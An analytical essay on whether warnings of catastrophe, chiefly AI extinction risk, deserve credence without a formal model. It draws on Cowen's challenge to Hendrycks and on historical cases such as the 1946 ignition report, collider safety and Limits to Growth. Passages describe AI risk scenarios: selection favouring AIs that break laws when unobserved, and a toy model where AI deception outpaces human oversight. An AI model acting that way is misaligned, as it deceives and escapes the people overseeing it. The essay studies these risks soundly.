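# When Is It Fair to Demand a Formal Model of a Catastrophe?

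## The demand for a model, and what it could mean

When someone warns of a catastrophe, a critic may answer that the warning deserves no credence until it comes with a model of how the catastrophe would happen. This reply comes up in arguments over epidemics, the climate and the financial system. Since 2023 it has been prominent in the debate over whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction.

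People use "model" loosely in these exchanges. A formal model is a set of explicit assumptions, usually in equations or code, from which conclusions can be calculated. A causal mechanism is the chain of steps from a cause to the harm, which people can describe in words or equations. A warning may give a mechanism without a formal model, as when a doctor explains that a virus will get past temperature checks at airports because it spreads before symptoms appear.

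### "Model this!"

The best-known instance of the demand began with a paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues from two premises. The first is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. The second is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competing companies and armies will copy whichever systems perform best and drop human oversight to keep up. If both hold, the most influential AI agents will probably have little regard for people.

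To show that selection applies to software at all, Hendrycks used three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems plausibly meet all of them. The argument runs mainly in words and invented scenarios (a firm relaxes its AI's instruction from "don't break the law" to "don't get caught breaking the law"), and Hendrycks noted that he had simplified it for a wide audience. Behind it stands a piece of mathematics, the Price equation, which in the simplest case, where each generation copies the last one faithfully, reads:

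change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w*

Here *z* is how much of some trait an individual has and *w* is how many copies it leaves. The covariance, Cov, is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. So if ruthless AIs get copied more than gentle ones, average ruthlessness rises. But the equation is true of any population, so someone still has to find the sign and size of the covariance. Hendrycks argued that it is positive for ruthlessness, because an agent that can break the law when nobody is looking has more options than one that cannot. He did not specify the size, but said that selection would be intense if AIs adapt quickly, vary a lot and face hard competition.

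Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, responded in April 2023 with a post on his blog, Marginal Revolution, titled *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans? Model this!* Cowen called Hendrycks a serious person, noted that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%, and said he could not understand why Hendrycks found his own paper so convincing. Cowen admitted that he had written plenty of papers that were strings of verbal arguments. But evolutionary biology and economics are full of models, and he asked why nobody had applied them to this case before leaping to such an extreme conclusion.

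Cowen asked for two assumptions in any such model. The first was that people, at least in the early days, will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, as they already preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. In the Price equation, this assumption concerns the sign of the covariance. If customers pass over ruthless systems, ruthlessness declines. Cowen allowed that some customers may want ruthless agents, and thought the main question was how many would want them and for what jobs. The current version of Hendrycks's paper gives a partial answer. A system can win customers by merely appearing useful, and people under competitive pressure choose what keeps them competitive, so their choices act as natural selection. Cowen had seen passages that touched on the point but no clear treatment of how a large number of separate buyers would choose.

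The second assumption was that people can use incentive contracts. Economists study these under the name of the principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) wants good work from another (the agent) whose effort it cannot observe. A textbook version shows what Cowen had in mind, and it is also a fair specimen of a formal model. An agent chooses an effort *e*, which costs it *e*²/2. The result is worth *e* plus or minus some luck. The principal pays a fixed sum plus a share *b* of the result, and the agent then does best by setting *e* = *b*. Effort net of its cost is greatest at *e* = 1, so the ideal share is the whole result. An agent that is indifferent to risk will accept that arrangement in return for a lower fixed sum, and the principal loses nothing by being unable to watch. This is the "first-best result" that Cowen thought people might obtain from risk-neutral AIs. An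 agent that dislikes risk wants compensation for bearing the luck, and under standard assumptions the best share drops to

*b* = 1 / (1 + *r*σ²)

where *r* measures the dislike of risk and σ² the variance of the luck. If *r*σ² equals 1, the agent supplies half the ideal effort. Cowen put the same result in words: risk-averse AIs would shirk too much but would still do a fair amount of work. And if they shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them, which leads back to the first assumption. All of this depends on an agent that wants the pay and a principal that can measure the result and enforce the terms. Whether a very capable AI would fit that description is a further matter, and a model-builder would have to take a position on it.

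Cowen asked for a model partly because it might reveal some "outs", conditions under which the disaster does not happen. With the future of the world at stake, he thought the effort plainly worth making. He also asked Hendrycks how secure, robust and validated a model must be before a well-known person in the field feels justified in announcing an estimate above 80%, and which professional standards for communicating risk Hendrycks was following. These questions would matter even if the estimate were right, because an estimate from the director of a safety organisation affects people who cannot check it. Cowen returned to risk communication when the Center for AI Safety issued a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In *What the AI ‘extinction’ warning gets wrong*, he predicted more backlash than agreement and named the word "extinction"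 as the first problem.

### From a model to a model tested on data

In May 2023 Cowen repeated the challenge in stronger form on EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's podcast. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, quotes the main passages. Cowen was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has argued for two decades that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, and people who share that view and complain that nobody listens. Cowen said he had asked many well-informed people for an "actual mathematical model" of how the world is supposed to end, and as far as he could tell none existed, though there were many models for COVID and climate change. He said people don't have to like those models, but they can look at them and make up their minds, and researchers then test them against data. He added that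 he wasn't dismissing any idea, and that he was inviting the worried to join "the discourse of science" by showing their assumptions.

The challenge was also political. According to the episode description, which Cowen reprinted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he argues that the worriers are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. He doubts that powerful AI will lead to catastrophe, but he does expect AI to become more powerful. When a friend asked in August 2026 what could stop or significantly slow its advance, he answered, "Not much." According to the Cato Institute, he also joined hundreds of economists, AI researchers and industry figures in signing a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years.

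The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a related demand on 6 June 2023, in a manifesto for his firm, a16z (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*). He called the belief that AI could cause human extinction non-scientific and asked, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asked how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. The reply he mostly heard was that he could not prove extinction would not happen.

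### Three strengths of the demand

Cowen and Andreessen asked for different things, and Cowen's request changed between April and May. The weakest version of the demand requires a causal story in explicit steps, so that a listener can say which step she rejects. A stronger version requires a mathematical model whose conclusion follows by calculation. The strongest also requires fitting the model to data and checking it against observations that could have contradicted it.

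There is some evidence that speakers often leave out what even the weakest version of the demand asks for. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a group of language models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. Of the 1,943 conclusions it found, three quarters rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. About a third of all causal premises went unstated, against fewer than a tenth of factual ones. On extinction, the optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do at present, but they disagree on questions such as how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. The method is limited because the language models had to infer the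 missing premises by assuming that each speaker was coherent, and because people talk more loosely on a podcast than they write in a paper. Still, if the dispute is about mechanisms and speakers leave about a third of their causal premises unstated, a request to spell out the mechanism addresses the part in dispute.

An exchange under the forum post illustrates the wide gap between a mathematical model and a tested one. One reader had built a preliminary model in code, in which the alignment of AI systems (roughly, how far they do what people want) rises at first, then falls rapidly once their skill at deception exceeds people's capacity to oversee them. The reader thought it too simple to be strong evidence, sent it to Cowen, and reported that he agreed, calling it cool "but not actual evidence". If the report is accurate, an explicit model with a catastrophic turn was not enough for Cowen,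 who wanted something closer to the COVID models he had praised. Another commenter argued that any mathematics at this stage would be a "pretense of knowledge", because so little is known about which technical paths AI will take or what preferences an advanced system would have. The post also linked to a betting market on whether Cowen would agree, by 15 October 2023, that somebody had developed an actual mathematical model. The market was to pay out if he publicly acknowledged one, and the post gave no other test of what would qualify.

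Andreessen's questions don't quite fit this scale, because a hypothesis can be testable without equations. "Systems trained in this way will lie to their overseers when lying benefits them" can be tested without any model of the economy or of evolution. A mathematical model, meanwhile, can be explicit and still make no prediction that anyone could check before the disaster. By September 2026 Cowen had moved to another kind of test. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, describes him as challenging people worried about AI to make predictions that people could invest on. The investment advice Yglesias had received from such people was mostly optimistic, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. They expect AI to transform the economy and also see some real chance that it ends in extinction, and in financial markets the first expectation dominates. Yglesias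 found it a little embarrassing for them that their view wasn't easier to distinguish from plain optimism about AI. A bet of this kind can test whether somebody expects AI to be powerful, but Cowen expects that too.

Whether a warning can meet a strong version of the demand depends partly on how legible the risk is. A legible risk is one that decision-makers can readily see, measure or model. An epidemic in its second month is fairly legible, because hospitals count the sick and the dead every day. An illegible risk is hard to state, measure or model, and it may be real or imaginary. Legibility depends on the instruments and records available to the people assessing the risk. Nobody has a record of past human extinctions to fit a model to, for example.

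### Belief, attention and costly action

A critic who demands a formal model also has to decide what to withhold until somebody provides one. The critic may withhold belief that the catastrophe is likely, attention (research time, money for study or a place on an agenda), or costly action (such as a ban, an evacuation or a slowdown of an industry).

A person can reasonably refuse one of these and grant another. In 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who was founding an institute for mathematical work on AI safety, invited Timothy Gowers to join its scientific advisory panel. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explained that he accepted even though he did not know how worried he ought to be and so did not share Tsimerman's level of concern. The stakes were high enough that he wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the question,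 and he resolved to start doing so himself. He gave the question his attention without accepting Tsimerman's belief, and this does not commit him to a view on an international treaty to slow AI down, which Tsimerman expects would do far more for safety than better theory. People can also act without belief, as they do when they buy fire insurance without expecting their house to burn.

A false alarm occurs when people act on a warning but the danger isn't real, and a miss occurs when the danger is real but nobody acts. Demanding a tested model before a government closes an industry protects against an expensive false alarm but leads to more misses. If the same demand is made before anyone may spend a year studying the question, it protects against very little expense.

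Cowen applied his condition unevenly across the three. He did not accept the figure of 80%, and joked that he could talk Hendrycks down to 79%. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander accused him of reasoning from "nobody can predict this" to "it will be fine". Cowen also resisted giving the state new powers. But he gave the arguments his attention freely, citing page numbers in Hendrycks's paper and asking his readers for models that used his two assumptions. Andreessen granted that new technologies have often led to bad outcomes and that the arguments deserved an answer on their merits, but he went further than Cowen, calling the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity a category error and comparing the people who hold it to an apocalyptic cult. He demanded a testable hypothesis in reply to the most drastic measures then under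 discussion, from a ban on AI development to air strikes on data centres, and to the claim that such measures are justified as long as nobody can rule out a catastrophe.

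## What a formal model adds to a warning, and what it leaves uncertain

Cowen hoped that a model of AI catastrophe would identify conditions under which the catastrophe doesn't happen. Models often do this, and a small one from development economics shows how. Economists had argued its central claim in words for more than forty years before anyone put it into equations.

### A country stuck in poverty

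In 1943 the economist Paul Rosenstein-Rodan argued that a poor country can get trapped in poverty. Nobody builds modern factories because too few people can afford the goods, and too few people can afford the goods because nobody has built the factories. A "Big Push" of investment in many industries at once would be profitable, even though each investment would lose money on its own. Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny published a formal version of the argument in 1989, and Paul Krugman's *The Fall and Rise of Development Economics* gives a simplified one.

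In an example with invented numbers, an economy produces many goods and has 100 workers for each. One worker makes one unit by traditional methods. A modern factory needs 30 workers to run at all, plus half a worker for every unit, and must pay them more than the traditional wage. It can't raise its price, because traditional producers would undercut it.

If one entrepreneur modernises alone, she still sells 100 units. She needs 30 + 50 = 80 workers, so she makes a profit only if she pays less than 25% above the traditional wage. If every industry modernises together, the 100 workers in each produce (100 − 30) / 0.5 = 140 units, the higher incomes pay for the extra goods, and factories make a profit as long as the wage premium is under 40%. The country therefore industrialises without help if the premium is below 25%, and never does if it is above 40%. In between, it can either stay traditional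 or industrialise, and a Big Push would move it from the first state to the second.

Writing the argument this way forces the author to state that factories have economies of scale (the fixed 30 workers), which the early writers had left vague. In the model, the trap appears even though every firm is rational and well informed. This answers the many economists who dismissed the story as inconsistent because sensible firms would adopt the better technology. The calculation also supplies two thresholds, which the verbal versions lacked, and shows that the result depends on the 30 fixed workers. Without them, both thresholds rise to 100% and the trap disappears. Finally, somebody can measure wages in a real country and find that they lie outside the range. Krugman's summary is that the model showed the trap might be true, whereas the verbal versions had made it look like something that must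 be true. The model does not establish whether any actual country is in such a trap.

Krugman mainly writes about the long gap before 1989. Economies of scale lead to large firms with power over prices, and until the mid-1970s economists had no general way to model an economy made up of such firms. As their standards of rigour rose, economists dropped ideas they could not model. Krugman thinks a paper like Rosenstein-Rodan's would have been unpublishable after 1970, and recalls that students in the 1970s found the ideas more meaningless than wrong.

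He compares this with the mapping of Africa. Fifteenth-century European maps relied on travellers' reports, and showed Timbuktu and the River Niger as well as people with mouths in their stomachs. Later mapmakers included only what reliable observers had visited with sextant and compass. They drew the coastlines very accurately but left the interior blank, omitting even real rivers, until explorers filled it in again. Meteorologists similarly stopped paying attention to folk wisdom about clouds while they studied wind and pressure. In 1919, a group of Norwegian scientists found that the shapes and heights of clouds do show how a storm is developing.

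Krugman still sides with the modellers. He argues that people who reject models rely on metaphors, which are models that nobody has checked, and he thinks progress may require a temporary loss of knowledge. His history has a bias that he doesn't discuss, because he chose an idea, the Big Push, that economists eventually modelled, and people don't write essays about confused ideas that deserved to disappear. But the finished model takes three pages, two equations and a diagram, and he suspects that someone could have written it in 1955. Economists were entitled to doubt the Big Push while it had no model, but they also stopped working on it, which probably delayed the model.

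### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

During the Second World War, some physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The heat would make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing energy that would heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction round the world. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, as saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

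Physicists did the calculations before the first test in July 1945, and Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a Los Alamos report in August 1946. A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy from reactions faster than it loses it. The air loses energy mainly through radiation that electrons give off when nuclei deflect them. Most of this radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. Both rates depend on temperature, and if the losses are greater at every temperature, there is no ignition point.

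Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They treated every collision between nitrogen nuclei as a reaction, assumed that each one released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), and left out effects that would have made the fire harder to sustain. They also considered hydrogen, in case an explosion raised clouds of steam from the ocean. Energy losses still exceeded gains throughout. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and around 10 MeV, or roughly 100 billion degrees, losses were only about twice the gains, which the physicists called disquieting. But only bombs far larger than any then planned could produce such temperatures, and in a fireball of that size the electrons would lose still more energy to light passing through it.

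This was persuasive because the physicists needed only a ceiling on the reaction rate, not the true rate, and nuclei can't react more often than they collide. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, said in a 1991 interview that Konopinski's work had "put the question really at rest", according to a transcript quoted by Physics Forums user undefined314. The report was more careful. It concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

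In a different calculation eight years later, American weapons designers badly underestimated the yield of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, tested on 1 March 1954. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts the predicted yield at five to six megatons, while Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a range of four to eight. The bomb yielded 15. Its fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers had expected only lithium-6 to contribute, but the lithium-7 also reacted and supplied much of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

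Bravo's designers understood the general physics and knew that a mistake could kill people. But their predicted yield was a best estimate, and a reaction they left out made the actual yield roughly three times as large. Models of finance and of the climate have also omitted the process that mattered most. Bravo's error was larger than the narrowest margin in the 1946 report. A surprise in the nitrogen reactions could not have overturned that report, because it had already counted every collision as a reaction. It had no such protection against a process it left out, and it left open the remote possibility of some less simple kind of burning.

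### Colliders, and the chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out what this kind of failure does to a small probability. Their test case was the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth, either by making a black hole or by creating "strange matter" that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. Physicists had answered with detailed safety studies. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A study can calculate only the risk if its own argument holds, P(X|A). The risk that people actually face is

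P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose a study reports a risk of one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the study is seriously flawed, and if it is, the risk is one in a thousand. The case where the study is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the total risk. The case where it is flawed contributes one in a thousand times one in a thousand, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the study is wrong.

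To judge whether one in a thousand is a fair guess for the flaw, Ord and colleagues looked at retractions of biomedical papers. One statistical estimate was that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. This is a rough guide, because many flawed papers are never retracted and physics may be more reliable than medicine. Ord and colleagues also distinguished three ways an argument can fail. The theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years without knowing that radioactivity heats it. The model may leave something out, as at Castle Bravo. Or the calculation may contain a mistake, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

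Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, physicists put the risk from strange matter below two in a billion per year of operation, because cosmic rays cause similar collisions all over the universe and stars have survived them. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. The physicists had also overlooked that observers can exist only where their planet has survived, which makes the Earth's survival weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after the collider had run for five years. When they corrected for it, they got a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw was harmless, but nobody knew that when the collider was switched on.

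Later figures were smaller still. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. At that size, the total risk depends on how likely the reasoning is to be wrong and how bad things would be if it were, not on the calculated number.

Safety studies can improve on this by using arguments that fail independently. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Steven Giddings and Mangano built their 2008 study of CERN's Large Hadron Collider in layers. They argued that several theories imply any small black hole would evaporate at once. If a hole didn't evaporate, it should also be unable to shed its electric charge, so charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have lodged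 in the Earth and other bodies, without apparent harm. If that argument also failed, either a hole would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or similar holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues accepted that the combined case was much stronger than any single argument, but they didn't think it sufficient. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the whole argument had a one in ten thousand chance of failing, then the risk of disaster after such a failure would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good grounds for assuming that it was.

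Their own reasoning is weak here because no calculation supplies P(X|not A), the risk if the study is flawed. A reader who thinks that risk is still only one in a million will get a total of two in a billion from the same formula, which is hardly alarming. I would trust the formula to show when a tiny probability is uninformative, but not to determine the right probability. The collider has since run for years without disaster, but we would expect that whether the risk was one in a billion or one in a million.

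The formula also applies to warnings. Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument raises extremely low estimates and reduces extremely high ones. If a model's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe were 80%, and a reader gave the model an even chance of being sound and thought the risk was 10% otherwise, the reader's estimate should be 45%, which is much lower than the model's but still a serious risk.

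### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 bestseller, modelled how a catastrophe would happen, whereas the atmospheric and collider calculations modelled why one would not. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it for the Club of Rome, an international group worried about humanity's long-term future. Their computer model, World3, linked population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources in about 150 variables. In its standard run, industry grows until resources become expensive to extract. Extraction then takes capital away from farming and from replacing worn-out machinery, so output falls, and then population falls too. When the team doubled the stock of resources, growth continued until pollution caused the collapse instead. They concluded that without major change in the system, growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the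 latest".

The economist William Nordhaus criticised this mathematical model of a catastrophe even though it was published and documented in detail. In 1973 he attacked an earlier version, by the engineer Jay Forrester, in "Measurement Without Data". In *Lethal Model 2*, Nordhaus (1992) objected that the team's updated book invented equations and definitions instead of building on existing knowledge, that the original team had not statistically estimated the equations for people's behaviour, and that both versions ruled out continuing technological progress.

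He then built a much smaller model to find out what was producing the collapse. In it, output per person falls because a growing population shares a fixed amount of land and because resources run down. Technological progress pushes the other way. Output per person grows if

*h* > (1 − ω − δ) *n* + λμ

where *h* is the yearly rate of technological progress, *n* is population growth and μ is the share of the remaining resources that people use each year. The weights ω, δ and λ are the shares of labour, capital and resources in production. Nordhaus set them at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, with population growing by 1% a year and resources shrinking by 0.5%. The threshold is then 0.2 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.25% a year. Progress in rich countries had historically run at 1 to 2%. Just below the threshold living standards decline without end, and just above it they rise without end.

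So the assumption about technology decided the outcome, but the team had not varied it in its own checks. In those checks, the team had doubled resources and farm yields and removed the limits on pollution. Nordhaus wrote that dead rabbits coming out of the hat were no surprise when "nothing but dead bunnies have been put in". Such checks can also mislead because changing one input at a time misses effects that appear only when several change together, as *8 quick tips for data-model integration in ecology* (2025) warns.

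Nordhaus's optimistic result assumed that capital and labour can substitute for scarce resources, and he did not claim it ruled out catastrophe. He wrote that if some resource is truly essential and technology doesn't improve, even perfect markets can't prevent decline. He called the question an empirical one and added that past false alarms don't prove we are safe. The team also had a reply on technology. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, points to a World3 scenario with technological progress of 4% a year, well above historical rates, in which output still eventually declines because the technology becomes too costly. Running either model again therefore won't settle the disagreement, which is partly about how technology enters the equations.

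The 1992 update of the book gave dates, and enough time has passed to check some of them against data. According to Nordhaus, its baseline had food per person peaking in 1994 and then falling by 40% over three decades, and industrial output per person peaking around 2010. Neither fall happened. Critics have also made mistakes. A popular claim is that the first book predicted resources would run out by 1990, but as Herrington notes, the downturns in its graphs all come after 2000.

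She compared four scenarios from the 2004 version with data on ten variables. The two that fitted best were one in which pollution causes a collapse and the high-technology one, in which the decline is moderate. They barely differ before 2020, so her data could not distinguish between them. Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, used a computer to adjust 35 of the model's parameters to fit the historical record. The overall error fell by 18%, and the new version showed a collapse between 2024 and 2030 because resources ran out. So two studies using the same model and much the same data gave different causes for the downturn, and one left open whether there would be a collapse at all.

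Some of the fitted values are also hard to believe. The share of working-age people in the labour force came out at 1.02, though a share cannot exceed 1. Nebel and colleagues cautioned against relying on the timing of the peak, though they wrote that industrial output had reached its peak "today". *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* interprets their curve as implying a significant slump in 2025 or earlier. But in *Global Industrial Production Picked Up in 2026Q1*, Gweder and Silungwe (2026) reported for the International Monetary Fund that world industrial production rose by 0.5% in the first quarter of 2026. The prediction could still come true by 2030, but the evidence so far is against it.

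Part of the trouble with World3 was how it was presented. *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) describes it as a model of ideas, useful for exploring how feedbacks might interact, and says that its makers presented it as something more scientific while its critics attacked it as a forecast. Modellers can avoid this by stating a model's limits. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) derives thresholds for planetary collapse from a deliberately minimal set of equations, and states that they are not a calibrated prediction and that finding out which limit comes first requires measurement.

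If someone gave Cowen a model of AI catastrophe, it would probably resemble World3 or the Big Push more than the 1946 report. It could show that the steps fit together, where the threshold lies and which quantities most need measuring, and that would justify paying people to measure them. It would not by itself justify a confident probability, high or low, because the modeler could have chosen different assumptions. The 1946 physicists could draw a stronger conclusion because they had an upper bound that held whatever the measurements turned out to be. Nobody has found such a bound for most arguments about catastrophe.

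## How much a missing model counts against a warning

Many warnings of catastrophe come with no formal model. In his post on Marginal Revolution, Cowen treated the lack of a model as a reason to doubt Hendrycks's conclusion. It may be one, but its strength depends on how often people produce formal models of real dangers and how often they produce them for dangers that turn out not to exist.

Probability theory turns this comparison into a ratio, which multiplies the odds that the danger is real:

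new odds = old odds × P(no model | danger real) / P(no model | danger not real)

Suppose a reader thinks a danger has a 5% chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 19. Capable people have tried hard to model it and failed. She thinks they would fail 20% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it were not. (The second figure is below 100% because people can also model dangers that don't exist.) The first figure is a quarter of the second, so her odds fall to 1 to 76, or about 1.3%. If people tried but the subject is hard to model, the figures might be 70% and 90%, and her estimate would fall only from 5% to 3.9%. If hardly anyone tried, the figures might be 95% and 98%, and her estimate would fall only to about 4.9%.

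These percentages are invented, but they also determine how much a successful model would change her belief. Finding one would raise it from 5% to about 17% after a hard search, or to about 12% if hardly anyone had looked. So when few people have looked, the lack of a model should change her belief much less than finding one would.

How much a missing model counts also depends on what she accepts as a model. Someone can write toy equations for almost any disaster in an afternoon, so their presence or absence is weak evidence about whether the danger is real. A model that has passed tests against data is much better evidence. But nobody is likely to have one for an unprecedented event, even if the danger is real, so its absence is only weak evidence against the warning.

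### Effort, difficulty, time and motive

The reader's percentages are guesses about the people who might have built the model. When Cowen complained, those people had made little effort to model AI risk. *A basic economics style model of AI existential risk*, a blog post written about a year later, reports that people worried about AI had mostly ignored his call. The post's writer had at first thought that the argument was simple enough without a model, that a modeller has enough freedom to get any result, and that Cowen did not seem open to persuasion. One commenter on Cowen's challenge offered $300 for a model of how returns on investment in AI would change as AI improved itself, but that would pay for only a little of an economist's time.

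Scott Alexander gives a medical example of this on Astral Codex Ten. When people worried that the new coronavirus might pass from person to person, doctors searched the literature, found no studies on the question, and announced that there was no evidence of it, although there was also no evidence that it couldn't spread that way. The announcement would have been reassuring if researchers had looked for transmission and failed to find it.

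Cowen also pointed out that people had been discussing AI risk seriously for 20 years without producing a model. The lack of a model becomes stronger evidence over time only if people are trying to build one. Suppose that steady work has an 8% chance each year of producing a model if the danger is real, and a 1% chance if it isn't. One year without a model then lowers a 5% belief in the danger to 4.7%, and twenty years lower it to 1.2%. If people discussed the danger for twenty years but nobody worked on a model, the belief would stay at 5%. The Big Push went without a model for 46 years, but for much of that time hardly anyone was working on one.

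Some steps in an argument are harder to model than others. Samuel Dylan Martin made this point in an online exchange with Brenton, who had set up the betting market on Cowen's challenge. Nobody has a mathematical model of how likely the United States and China are to fight over Taiwan. Governments run war games and ask experts instead. Physicists can model fission in detail, but they can't calculate whether Iran's leaders will decide to build a bomb. Even the COVID models that Cowen praised combined standard equations for the spread of infection with guesses about how the public would behave, and some of the behavioural science turned out to be wrong. Martin concluded that a fair critic would ask for explicit models of the technical steps and accept expert judgement on the political ones. So a missing model of how a virus spreads should count against a warning much more than a missing model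 of how a parliament will respond.

People who want to raise an alarm may build a model whether or not the danger is real. Nuclear winter, for example, is the theory that soot from burning cities would block sunlight and cause worldwide famine. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor writes that the models behind it came largely from scientists who openly hoped to frighten world leaders out of using nuclear weapons. If he is right, the existence of those models is weaker evidence for the danger. By the same reasoning, a missing model counts more against a warning when a skilled and motivated group has failed to produce one.

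Worried AI researchers had a motive to persuade people, but many apparently thought a model would not persuade them. Sceptical economists had the skill to build one but no reason to model a danger they did not believe in. Few of them had modelled safety either, and *A basic economics style model* ends by making Cowen's demand of anyone who thinks the risk is minimal. The lack of a model of safety is also evidence against safety, though weak for the same reasons. In 2023 AI was nearer to the case where hardly anyone had tried to build a model than to the case where capable people had tried hard and failed. A reader who began with a 5% estimate of the risk should have lowered it by one percentage point at most.

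### Where the starting figure comes from

The 5% was arbitrary, and it affects the answer more than the missing model does. The table gives the reader's belief, for three starting points, after she learns there is no model.

| What she knows about the search | Starting at 50% | Starting at 5% | Starting at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable people tried hard | 20% | 1.3% | 0.025% |
| People tried, but the subject is hard to model | 44% | 3.9% | 0.08% |
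| Hardly anyone tried | 49% | 4.9% | 0.1% |

People who argue about AI do start this far apart. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, bgarfinkel describes worried people who ask how the world would look different if AI were *not* going to kill everyone. The question makes sense only to somebody who starts with a high probability of catastrophe and wants evidence to lower it. Others, including bgarfinkel, start with a low probability and want arguments to raise it. Two such people can agree on how much a missing model should count against a warning and still end up with very different probabilities.

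The same post explains why a vague danger can remain worrying even to someone who expects it to come to nothing. On first hearing of a possible threat to human survival, a person might reasonably give it a 10% probability. Suppose that understanding the threat clearly would lower her estimate to 1% nine times in ten and raise it to 91% the tenth time. The average is still 10%, so she should keep that estimate until she understands the threat better, even though she will probably end up less worried. A climate scientist can often resolve such a worry with data, but someone studying future AI usually can't, and so stays at 10%.

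### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Cowen would reply that nobody has grounds for the 10% figure. In March 2023, shortly before he challenged Hendrycks, he argued that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had any real idea what would follow, and that the same is true of AI. He saw extinction as one distant possibility among many, so the mere fact that it is possible "should not impress you very much". He also thought that people who reason about the future from a blank slate talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easy to describe and it is hard to foresee how a changed society will hold together. His default was to go ahead with AI, since most people looking back would accept the printing press even with the wars of religion.

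Alexander called this the safe uncertainty fallacy, the inference that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. He imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody could say what the ship would do, and that uncertainty would not be comforting. He then tried to repair Cowen's argument in three ways.

One repair is to argue that things which kill all of humanity are very rare, so we should keep our estimate of the risk near zero unless there is a strong case for raising it. Alexander replied that the rate depends on what one counts. None of about a hundred major inventions since agriculture has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0%. But he also counted about a dozen times when a more intelligent species succeeded an earlier human ancestor, and the ancestor always disappeared, which suggests a risk near 100%. The second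 comparison is weaker than it sounds, since some of those ancestors may have evolved into their successors rather than lost to them. Freitas-Groff (2023) collected such comparisons in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* as starting points for a forecast, and knew of no earlier attempt, largely because superhuman AI has no precedent. Choosing among the comparisons requires an argument, which Cowen had not given.

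Another way to try to repair the argument is to count possible futures, but the answer depends on how many are listed. If extinction is one of a hundred, its chance comes out at 1%. The aliens might also be scientists, missionaries, or traders who want uranium, and adding each of these to the list makes extinction look less likely without making anybody safer. Extinction is also an outcome that many different futures may share, and their chances add up, so it can't be treated as a single future in the way Cowen needs.

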